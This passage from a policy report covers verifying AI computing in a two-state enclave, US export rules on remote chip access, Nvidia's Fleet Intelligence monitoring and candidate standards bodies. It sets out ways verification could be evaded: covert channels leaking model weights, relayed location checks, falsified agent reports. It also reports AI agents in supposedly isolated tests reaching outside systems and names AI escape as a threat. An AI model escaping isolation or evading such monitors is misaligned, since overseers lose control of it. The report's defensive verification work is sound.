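*Isolation* forces information through the recorders. Apart from the monitored cables, the servers should have no usable connection to the outside. Cankaya does not think preventing every leak is realistic and aims to keep hidden channels below about 1,000 bits per second. The most important ones to block are radio signals and power lines, which filters and deliberate noise can disrupt. At that rate, copying out the 16 trillion bits of A's model would take about 500 years, but sending a short password or a "yes" would take less than a second.

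In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cankaya's threat model covers a dishonest operator and a dishonest verifier, but not an AI model that tries to escape while both are honest. The enclave's isolation should be tested against all three, because an agent might exploit a flaw that neither state planted.

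*Explained egress* means that the operator must be able to use the servers' inputs and the jobs that ran to reproduce nearly everything that leaves the servers. If the servers send out a file that no declared job could have produced, the replay will not match. The Secure Gateway Device makes the results of a secret job harder to smuggle out, but it does not stop the job from running or limit hidden messages in incoming prompts.

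*Accounting for capacity* is a finer version of Scher and Thiergart's search for unexplained chip-hours. Suppose an eight-accelerator server can produce 16,000 tokens a second, but the workloads in its records account for only 12,000. A quarter of its capacity, equal to two accelerators, is unaccounted for. The server may have been waiting for users, so the gap alone doesn't prove that it ran unrecorded work. Cankaya says research on this method was still under way and unpublished.

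*Memory wiping* can show that a machine has no room for a hidden model. The verifier fills the memory with incompressible random data, then asks for the contents of random positions. If the operator has kept 1 per cent of the memory for something else, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. On a server with eight B300s, 1 per cent of the accelerators' memory is 23 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 11 billion parameters.

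The operator could cheat by storing the missing random data on another server, but fetching it takes longer. A machine can read its own memory in 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while a request to another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use this delay to tell one server's memory from another's. Disconnecting the server during the test avoids the problem.

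Wiping the main memory of a large group of servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their drives takes hours. The operator can't do this constantly, but the enclave could schedule it whenever a server passes from one tenant to the other. This would also remove any secrets the previous tenant left behind.

### Getting the same result twice

The same model can give slightly different results on two machines, because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how the operator divides the work.

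A GPU usually processes several requests together as a *batch*, and the batch size can change the order too. According to Cankaya, batch size is the only relevant setting that changes while a finished model answers questions. The operator would record it along with fixed details such as the chip model, weights, software versions and number of chips sharing the work.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) provides some independent support through tests of small models that turn text into lists of numbers. With PyTorch, repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered them slightly. In one compressed format, the results also depended on which other inputs were in the batch, and differed by up to 0.03. For such software, the operator would have to keep the whole batch, which Cankaya also allows. In the enclave, a batch should contain requests from only one tenant, because replaying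 a mixed batch would require secrets from each tenant in it.

Replaying the work on a different chip can miss some false declarations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, compared Nvidia's A100 with its successor, the H100. Changing the format of the compressed weights produced a signal more than 20 times the background noise, but a change in batch size did not stand out. This matters for capacity accounting because an operator could process requests together, claim to have processed them one at a time, and use the time saved for secret work.

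Cankaya's solution is a program that imitates the order in which the original chip adds numbers. It has worked on a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is not optimised for speed, and A's model is 250 times as large. It would be easier for the enclave to keep some of its own accelerators for the replay room and rerun the work on identical chips, using the arrangement that withholds the recorded answer.

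A verifier can also accept small differences and test whether rounding explains them. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the operator used the declared model and settings, and all differences come from harmless numerical noise, or the operator changed something, such as the weights or their precision. The verifier reruns the model, measures how far the answers differ and decides which hypothesis fits.

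The permitted differences leave room for hidden messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The illustrative enclave at full output would need almost two and a half years to leak A's model. When the enclave releases only "pass" or "fail", the operator can't use this channel.

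Using whole numbers avoids the rounding problem because the order of addition doesn't change their sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that this method gave identical results on a CPU and a GPU. Its speed tests compare the program only with a slower version of itself, so they don't show how much speed a company would lose by switching from ordinary software.

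### Proofs instead of a sealed room

*Zero-knowledge proofs* might one day replace the sealed room. Such a proof lets A convince B that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model, so B's equipment would not have to handle A's secrets during the check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that each of the other methods relies on trusted hardware, needs at least one honest party among several, or gives only statistical evidence. Proofs avoid these limitations but take far more computing.

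In one test that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,200 proofs a day would require about 30 GPUs. Cankaya expects a model 100 times as large to take ten times as long, which would require about 300 GPUs, or almost a third of the illustrative enclave. This estimate is quite uncertain because it extrapolates a trend from smaller models.

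These proofs also use whole numbers, so their results do not exactly match those of ordinary AI software. The programs that imitate a chip's rounding might fix this mismatch, but how to run them inside a proof is still unsolved. For now, the sealed room is the more realistic choice.

### Cost, training and links between sites

Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The storage estimate fits this target, but it leaves out the guards, the replay clusters and the work of keeping software reproducible, which critics of the draft consider the largest item. A single unpredictable component can prevent an exact replay, and every software update might introduce one. If monitored machines become slow and awkward to use, companies will want to move their serious work elsewhere.

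The design works well for finished models because much of the common software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. Cankaya and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for a leading model whose results don't depend on the batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed. At least one critic accepted this argument for inference but not for training.

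Training is harder to verify because each step starts from the result of the one before. To replay a step, the verifier needs a copy of the model from just before it, which could take up 16 terabytes for A's model. The chips also exchange far more data during training than a boundary recorder could easily handle. Cankaya suggests either drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or recording random samples of the traffic inside it. The states could begin with finished models and test newly trained ones afterwards, but these tests might miss a flaw that someone hid in the model during training.

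A training run spread over several sites creates another gap, since data leaving one site could go to a secret data centre instead of the next site. If every site has recorders, the verifier can check that the hashes leaving one match the hashes entering another. For connections too fast to record in full, the verifier could sample fibres at random without telling the operator which ones. Supporters of the design think very large data centres will make links between sites less important. Harack and colleagues assumed the opposite, and a treaty should probably adopt their more cautious assumption. The illustrative enclave has only one hall, so it can ban multi-site training runs.

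The Glass Perimeter, a simplified version of Cankaya's design, suggests that training across several sites might help verification. In some newer methods, each group of chips trains alone for many steps between exchanges of results, so the verifier could replay one group's work without taking over the whole data centre. This is still speculative and depends on making training exactly reproducible.

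### Faults, false alarms and cheating

When a replay does not match, the mismatch alone does not show whether someone cheated. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory, as one innocent cause. The states need rules for such cases in advance, as with a broken seal in a nuclear inspection. Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps for determining whether a mismatch came from an error or cheating. The draft leaves those steps for others to write.

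The states could use the rate of honest faults to decide when to open a full investigation. Suppose tests show that these faults happen independently and average three a month. Eight or more would then occur in about 1.2 per cent of months, or about once every seven years, so the states could agree to investigate at eight. A cheat could still hide a few false records a month below that limit, so the inspectorate should also look for patterns, such as faults that always affect the same tenant's jobs.

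The enclave's limit on what results may reveal has to cover the verifier's equipment as well. B's replay cluster could deliberately give a wrong result to block a verdict, and B would learn one bit from the missing message. Each such bit should count towards the limit.

Judging what a job was for is less reliable than comparing numbers. Cankaya suggests using AI models to read the replayed requests and look for forbidden uses. Suppose such a model catches every forbidden request but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 0.1 per cent of requests are forbidden, 3,200 checks would produce about three correct alarms and 32 false ones. Critics worry that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until inspectors stop taking any alarms seriously.

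A neutral third party could examine the flagged requests inside the sealed room, as the Glass Perimeter proposes. With 35 alarms a day, a small team could probably keep up, but it would read many private requests from innocent users. The enclave can avoid most of this because both states approve each job in advance. There is a clear answer to whether a server ran the exact program and model in a signed job file, so the inspectors would need to use judgement mainly for jobs that accept new prompts or let an agent write code.

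### A sixteen-GPU test

*The Glass Perimeter* describes the remaining work as mostly engineering, which is too optimistic. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on these recorders. The review found good progress on methods for replaying work, but rated the security of the replay computers, the installation of recorders and physical security as not on track. Independent testers had not started attacking replay systems.

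Lucid, which develops ways to check the location and power use of AI chips, wants to start such attacks on a small scale. It plans to install equipment on two servers, each containing eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that will keep using the servers for real work. The equipment should verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded.

Unlike Cankaya's design, the first version relies on the chips' own attestation and records measurements of the network traffic instead of keeping the traffic itself. A separate circuit board in each server will start before the main processor, check the firmware and sign measurements of electricity use. Another computer will compare all the evidence with a signed description of the job. Lucid also intends to build a prototype replay system for the institute's testers to attack.

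The institute will write the attack plan, and Lucid will not review it in advance. The testers will try to forge attestation reports, falsify power measurements, smuggle data through the network and tamper with the hardware. The two sides will agree on publication rules beforehand and will publish the failures too. This is a good model for the enclave, whose operator should have no say over how others test it.

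One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing work from electricity use to within 10 per cent. On 16 GPUs, a 10 per cent error is less than two chips' worth of work. In the illustrative enclave, it would equal the work of about 102 accelerators, enough to reach the treaty limit discussed earlier in under four months. Power measurements can therefore support the other checks but not replace them. The other targets are to detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs, detect network traffic above an agreed level, and repair every serious flaw the testers find.

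The project is scheduled to take 18 months. Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty and will measure and limit hidden channels without eliminating them. It also says the result cannot check undeclared computers elsewhere. Nobody yet knows how to expand from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices that must sit in the path of the traffic and the need to prove that each one is installed correctly.

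## United States export conditions and Nvidia's checks on foreign data centres

On 19 November 2026, the United States began restricting who may use American chips in foreign data centres. Eleven days later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its monitoring software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs in data centres, although it checks far less about each one than Lucid hopes to check on its 16. Some foreign clusters therefore now face outside checks, but under one government's rules and with much of the checking done by one supplier, Nvidia.

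### Rented chips and the computing threshold

American law already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips while data centres in the region served customers in China.

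The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to an organisation that is from a restricted place or whose ultimate parent company is. The restricted places are Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

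National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. TechCrunch estimated 750 H100s or H200s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. Voice of America reports about 330 newer Nvidia chips, which fits a chip like the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000.

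The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not the total over time, so a customer just below it can still do a great deal of computing. At $10^{15}$ operations per second each, 750 chips would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the treaty limit discussed earlier, in about 15 days.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between sites that work as one system. But the threshold does not seem to apply to the total if a company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators.

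### Licences and customer checks

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 800 B200s to a start-up in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. The chip supplier would need a licence if it had reason to know about the arrangement, even though no Chinese company has an account at the data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them.

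Suppliers therefore have to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may also need to know about their customers' customers and how they use the chips. Existing contracts may not give them a right to that information.

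If a data centre starts serving restricted customers above the threshold after the sale, its operator may need a licence for chips it already has. Centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS decides applications case by case. According to Mondaq (2026), violations of US export controls in general carry a civil penalty of up to about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

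The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the recipients, their parent companies, the products and the quantities.

One exemption depends on the workload. Restricted companies may use any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if they use it for nothing else. A company claims the exemption by submitting an online report. An operator could report a language model's training run as work on a recommender system, and a BIS official reading the report would have no technical evidence to the contrary.

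The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to be claiming wider authority than before. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate.

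### What Fleet Intelligence reads from a GPU

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, mainly to help customers manage large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the machine without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

The data collected by Nvidia's monitoring service includes electricity use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, and how much traffic passes through its memory and its links to other GPUs, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The service also checks whether the servers have the same drivers and settings. Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a GPU. A separate product, Base Command, schedules jobs.

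Fleet Intelligence uses cryptographic attestation to establish the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation. An operator with H100s could presumably alter the open-source agent to report chips that are no longer there.

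The location comes partly from measurements of network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in a known place sends a message and receives the answer after $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ in kilometres to whatever answered is at most

$$d \leq \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

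An answer that reaches Singapore within 4 milliseconds of the request came from a chip no more than 400 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow answer does not show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its answer, and every extra 10 milliseconds adds 1,000 kilometres to the possible distance.

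A fast reply to a location check shows only that some machine nearby responded. Unless the chip itself signs a fresh nonce, a computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a GPU in Shanghai. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations for audits.

### The installation requirement and site visits

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. Nvidia then reportedly required it of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The November announcement extended the requirement to *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia gave no starting date.

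The figure of 100,000 GPUs is hard to judge because Nvidia has not published how many GPUs the foreign neoclouds own (Trading Center, *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri*). The figure is less than 3 per cent of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone.

Accounts also differ on who will use the results. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* describes a tool that customers use to prove their chips' identity and location to BIS auditors. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes Nvidia itself doing the verification during BIS inspections. Before the new requirement, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

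Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be. It has not said what happens to a customer who fails a check or refuses one. Visits are useful because software can miss a chip that someone has unplugged, but someone could still move a chip the day after an inspector leaves.

### Which chip, where, whose account and which workload

Together, the American rule and Nvidia's tools provide some evidence on four things a verifier would want to know about a foreign cluster, but the evidence on the workload is the weakest:

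| Question | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | Attestation and site visits | Fleet Intelligence has no attestation for Hopper chips |
| Where is it? | Network delay and site visits | Delay gives only a rough area, and visits are occasional |
| Whose account is it? | The operator's customer records | A customer may be acting for someone else |
| Which workload ran? | Electricity use and GPU activity | Different jobs can produce similar readings |

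The Singapore start-up's chips would pass every check of identity and location. The readings would not show that its model was for a Chinese company, so BIS would have to learn this from contracts, payments or an informant.

The readings might help distinguish heavy training from an idle server. But if the start-up trained two models of the same size, one on permitted data and one on prohibited biological data, the electricity use and network traffic could be almost identical. Fleet Intelligence also does not record hashes of the model, data or program, so it would have to be combined with signed job files or replayable records to show that only agreed workloads ran.

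### Gulf chip deals, outside testing and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025, the United States agreed to allow large exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Mondaq reports that the deals included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. Public accounts don't make clear what those users must report or who inspects their data centres. Under the November rule, shipments to the Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved organisations are involved. The US government therefore decides whom to trust before the chips leave, which gives outsiders no way to judge what happens afterwards.

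BIS has used an outside checker elsewhere. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the terms for exporting certain advanced chips to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' technical capabilities before each shipment. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the companies involved, but it must be American. Exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users.

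The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct BIS to require a way of locating exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026, and senators included a version in their annual defence bill. The Act had not become law when Mondaq published its account, which was before the November rule. If it becomes law, location checks would be a legal duty instead of a condition that Nvidia can set or drop.

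### An interested supplier as inspector

Nvidia can act faster than a legislature or an international body. It already has customers' addresses, staff who visit their sites and software on many of their servers. It can also withhold the next shipment. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that, after the rule appeared, Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A new inspectorate would need years to build similar reach. For the narrow purpose of finding smuggled chips, Nvidia's checks are probably much better than none.

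But Nvidia earns money from the companies it checks, and finding smuggling could damage its business. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his dealings with the firm and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Even if the count was right, investigators could hardly treat it as independent evidence, because it came from the seller.

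Pressure from Washington may instead make Nvidia stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that both houses of Congress were investigating alleged smuggling when the company announced the new checks. Nvidia has also created a team, led by a vice president for global intelligence and national security, to work with the intelligence community. This may reassure American officials, but a Chinese tenant would have good reason to worry about where its data goes.

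Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to the rule on 17 November, accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and saying the measures broke understandings between the two countries. He added that China would take the steps necessary to protect its rights and interests.

BIS can also reinterpret its rules without the agreement of anyone affected. It now claims that, since 2023, an older restriction has covered some of the foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims significant but contestable. Host governments also have little control. Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying its GPUs, even though the servers were going to Malaysia.

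### Clauses for licences and supplier data

If state B were China, a shared enclave with American chips might need permission from the US government. If the illustrative enclave's 1,024 accelerators were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 16 million, so letting B use the whole hall would exceed the threshold. A checking facility with 128 B200s would total about 4.6 million, which is below the threshold. It could still need a licence for other reasons, for example if a Chinese organisation bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power.

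The export licence should therefore be in place before construction starts, and should cover every planned tenant, spare parts and security updates. The agreement should also specify what happens if the supplier's government withdraws the licence. At a minimum, it should give tenants time to retrieve their encrypted data and allow the inspectorate to keep enough machines running to finish any disputed checks.

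*Supplier monitoring* should not send data directly to Nvidia. The enclave's operator might count as a foreign neocloud, so the states would have to negotiate an exemption from the Fleet Intelligence requirement or a modified version of it. The Fleet Intelligence agent is open source, so the inspectorate could adapt it to send readings to its own computers, with copies for both states. The enclave's limit on how often sensors may read electricity use should also apply to the agent.

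*Site visits* by Nvidia or BIS should happen only when inspectors from both states are present. The visitors could compare the chips with the inspectorate's register, but they should not connect their own equipment to a server. Both states should receive the same report, which should list any chips the visitors could not find.

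## Who could write the standard and who could audit it

Nvidia decides what its checks on foreign data centres cover, carries them out, and chooses what happens to a customer who fails. States A and B are unlikely to give any one organisation that much control over the shared enclave. They have to agree on who writes the rules and who enforces them, but they can reuse many existing technical specifications.

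### Existing standards and their gaps

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists 84 standards from 19 organisations that could help outsiders check what a data centre runs. The survey was a student project, supervised by Aarne, that used AI tools to find the standards, rate their relevance and look for gaps. Such tools can miss documents, so the list of standards is more reliable than the findings about gaps.

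Attestation has the best coverage. The list includes 17 attestation protocols, and Ruiloba Portilla rates 94 per cent of them as highly relevant. Five bodies matter most for an enclave:

| Body | Standards in the survey | Most useful work for an enclave | Recent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | 16 | Roles and message formats for attestation | Published a common format for attestation claims in April 2025 |
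| Trusted Computing Group, an industry body | 8 | The TPM and its record of how a server started | Still maintains TPM 2.0 as the base specification |
| DMTF, an industry body for computer management | 6 | SPDM, a protocol by which a GPU or network card reports its identity and measurements | Added quantum-resistant cryptography in 2025 |
| NIST | 3 | Firmware guidance and tests of cryptographic modules | Set September 2026 for retiring certificates under its older test standard |
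| ISO/IEC, two international standards organisations that work together | 11 | Common Criteria, a method for evaluating security products | Revised Common Criteria in 2022 |

None of these steps fills the gaps that Ruiloba Portilla found in the later stages of verification. No standard on the list specifies how to sample a data centre's records or replay a job, or how many matching results justify accepting the rest. None defines a format for commitments to records of AI workloads. There is also no standard for *verified disclosures*, which answer a question about the records without exposing them. Research designs such as Cankaya's come closest to providing rules for sampling and replay.

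The survey probably overstates some gaps. It lists only 14 per cent of the standards as applicable to GPUs, but another 56 per cent are neutral about accelerator type and may cover GPUs too. Ruiloba Portilla also found no standard for the protected channel between a processor's TEE and a GPU, although PCI-SIG, the industry body for connections inside a server, published a protocol for this purpose in 2022. For commitments, whoever writes the enclave standard could adapt the hash-tree format that the IETF published in 2013 for logs of websites' certificates.

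The lack of agreed procedures is harder to fix. No surveyed standard explains how outside auditors, a company's own staff or trusted software should approve the code that does the checking, and no single attestation system works across all manufacturers. Ruiloba Portilla warns that a law requiring hardware verification would have to either name particular manufacturers' systems, which could lock customers in, or accept several systems that give different levels of assurance.

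### Four jobs for different bodies

Somebody has to write the rules, accredit the auditors, inspect the site and rule on disputes. Suppose the inspectorate overlooks an unapproved program that ran for a month. If it also writes the rules, it can change them so that the program no longer counts as a violation. If it accredits itself, nobody else can disqualify it for incompetence. If it also rules on disputes, a state that complains about the inspection has to bring its complaint to the inspectorate.

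Britain let GCHQ hold several of these jobs in the Huawei case. That was acceptable because the inspections protected only one state's networks, whereas in the enclave two states need protection from each other.

Separating the job of writing the standard from the job of auditing it makes the system slower and more expensive, and rule writers who never visit the enclave may write rules that nobody can follow. The inspectorate should therefore advise on new rules but not vote on them.

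### Mutual recognition under Common Criteria

Governments already accept one another's security tests under Common Criteria, which covers products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer pays a laboratory approved by a national authority to test its product against published requirements. The authority then reviews the results and issues a certificate. More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise these certificates, so a product that passes in Germany does not need a second test in Japan. The national authorities also inspect one another periodically, which discourages leniency.

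Since 2014, this recognition has generally covered only the two lowest of seven assurance levels, or the lowest four if member countries jointly wrote the requirements for that type of product. A country can also refuse to recognize a certificate when its laws on protecting sensitive information require it to. China does not belong to the arrangement.

Evaluations can also take a long time. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002. The American authority later set a target of about six months per evaluation, to be met partly by using narrower and more precise requirements.

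Even strict evaluations can miss a serious flaw. In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab extracted secret keys from a widely used family of Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. This is worrying for an enclave because its operator might have the physical access that such an attack requires.

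States A and B could copy the jointly written requirements and the visits to each other's laboratories, but they should not copy automatic recognition of each other's certificates for anything that handles secrets. A certificate from either state could be enough for a cooling pump, but both states should test the filter that releases results.

### Laboratory tests under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is an American standard, which Canada also uses, for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that creates keys, encrypts data and signs messages. The enclave's key services would contain such modules. A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against one of four security levels. A joint American and Canadian programme then reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate.

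NIST writes the standard, accredits the laboratories and shares the final decision, so the laboratories do only one of the four jobs, testing. This arrangement may suit government agencies that want a reliable list of products to buy, but state B would have little reason to accept it if NIST were an agency of state A.

NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 and allowed seven and a half years for the last certificates under its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, to expire. In the mid-2020s, manufacturers often waited more than a year for the government review after a laboratory finished testing.

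A certificate can also mislead people about what the laboratory tested. In 2010, the German security company SySS showed that it could open several brands of certified encrypted USB sticks without the password. The encryption was sound, but the program that checked the password on the user's computer sent the same unlocking signal every time. The certificates covered the encryption module but not that program.

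Moreover, a certificate applies to a particular version. Suppose the enclave changes its server image once a month and every version needs a six-month laboratory test. On average, the number of versions in the queue would be

$$12 \text{ versions a year} \times 0.5 \text{ years} = 6$$

If laboratories had to test the server images, the servers would always run software six months out of date, possibly with known flaws. Laboratories should therefore test the devices that rarely change, such as the run counter, the traffic recorders and the filter for results. Experts from both states should review the server images jointly, because that is faster.

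### A joint commission of the two states

A commission with equal numbers from A and B could write rules that both governments would accept, because nothing could pass without the consent of both. An encouraging example is the joint agency that Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 to inspect their nuclear sites. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and the IAEA inspects the sites as well.

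The United States and China could start with something smaller, such as the coordinating group proposed in IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The group would have subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity experts. It would borrow its format from an existing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. IAPS designed the group to discuss incidents, but a similar subgroup could draft a technical standard.

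The main objection to a joint commission is that either state can stop it by staying away. Under New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, a joint commission handled questions about inspections. Russia postponed the meeting planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. The enclave's rules should therefore remain in force when the commission cannot meet, and the inspectorate should have the authority to keep applying them.

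### A treaty agency

An international agency could include more countries and employ its own inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition of countries that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous lines of research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. An agency with permanent staff could keep the expertise such an agreement needs, even as governments change.

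An AI agency could also reward countries for joining. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA supports peaceful uses of nuclear energy and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does the same for chemistry. The AI agency could offer its members safe AI applications, or perhaps time on the shared enclave for medical research.

But creating such an agency takes years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of negotiations, and entered into force in April 1997. An AI agency would also have to revise its rules as chips and training methods changed, which could be difficult if every member had a veto. The US government currently opposes global regulation of AI, so it is unlikely to support such an agency soon.

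### A technical standards body

Engineers from rival countries already work together in standards bodies. The United States and China are both members of ISO, and anyone can take part in the IETF and read its drafts. Ruiloba Portilla considers the IETF a natural place to combine attestation, protected inputs and outputs, and audit logs in one system.

These bodies can specify what an attestation report or a commitment should look like. They do not inspect buildings or decide whether a state has broken an agreement. They can also be slow. The IETF took about six years to develop its format for attestation claims.

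The main objection is that a government or company with enough expertise can influence the text in its own favour. In 2006, NIST published a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had worked on. Cryptographers showed the following year that its designer could have built in a way to predict the numbers. After leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that this had happened, in 2013, NIST withdrew the generator. In 2018, experts in an ISO committee rejected two encryption methods from the NSA, partly because they did not trust the agency. Open debate can therefore expose a weak proposal, but neither state should adopt a standard until its own experts have reviewed it.

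### Accredited private auditors

Private firms could supply trained people sooner than a new agency could hire them. These firms also have established methods for collecting evidence, documenting conflicts of interest and reviewing one another's work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators who understand models and possible attacks, and assurance professionals who know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai's company sells such audits, but the advice is sensible.

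An auditing firm may go easy on a paying client, which is also a risk with the audits that Apple commissions. Desai adds the example of a firm that evaluates controls it helped to design. In the enclave, no firm should audit equipment that it designed, sold or installed. The states could choose an auditor jointly by each striking names from a list of accredited firms until one remains.

Private auditors would also need clearance to handle state secrets, and state B may not trust auditors cleared by state A. Mixed teams would help, but they might still be better suited to testing devices and reviewing procedures than to examining secret jobs.

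### An industry consortium

Companies can publish a specification and working software at the same time. In 2026, OPAQUE, an American company that sells confidential computing software, announced an open standard for tamper-resistant records of what AI systems do. Its founding partner was the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance*, the records are meant to let regulators and auditors check for themselves whether a system followed predefined rules.

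An enclave could use such records if independent tests confirmed that they were reliable. But OPAQUE launched the standard together with its own product, OPAQUE 3.0, and had earlier bought cryptographic technology from TII. These ties create an incentive to write requirements that OPAQUE's product already meets. Competitors, customers and independent researchers would need equal votes on the standard before it could be considered neutral. Even then, a record that a program followed its rules would not show states A and B whether the rules were strict enough.

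### A possible division of the four jobs

No candidate is suitable for all four jobs. States A and B could divide them as follows:

| Job | Responsible body | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
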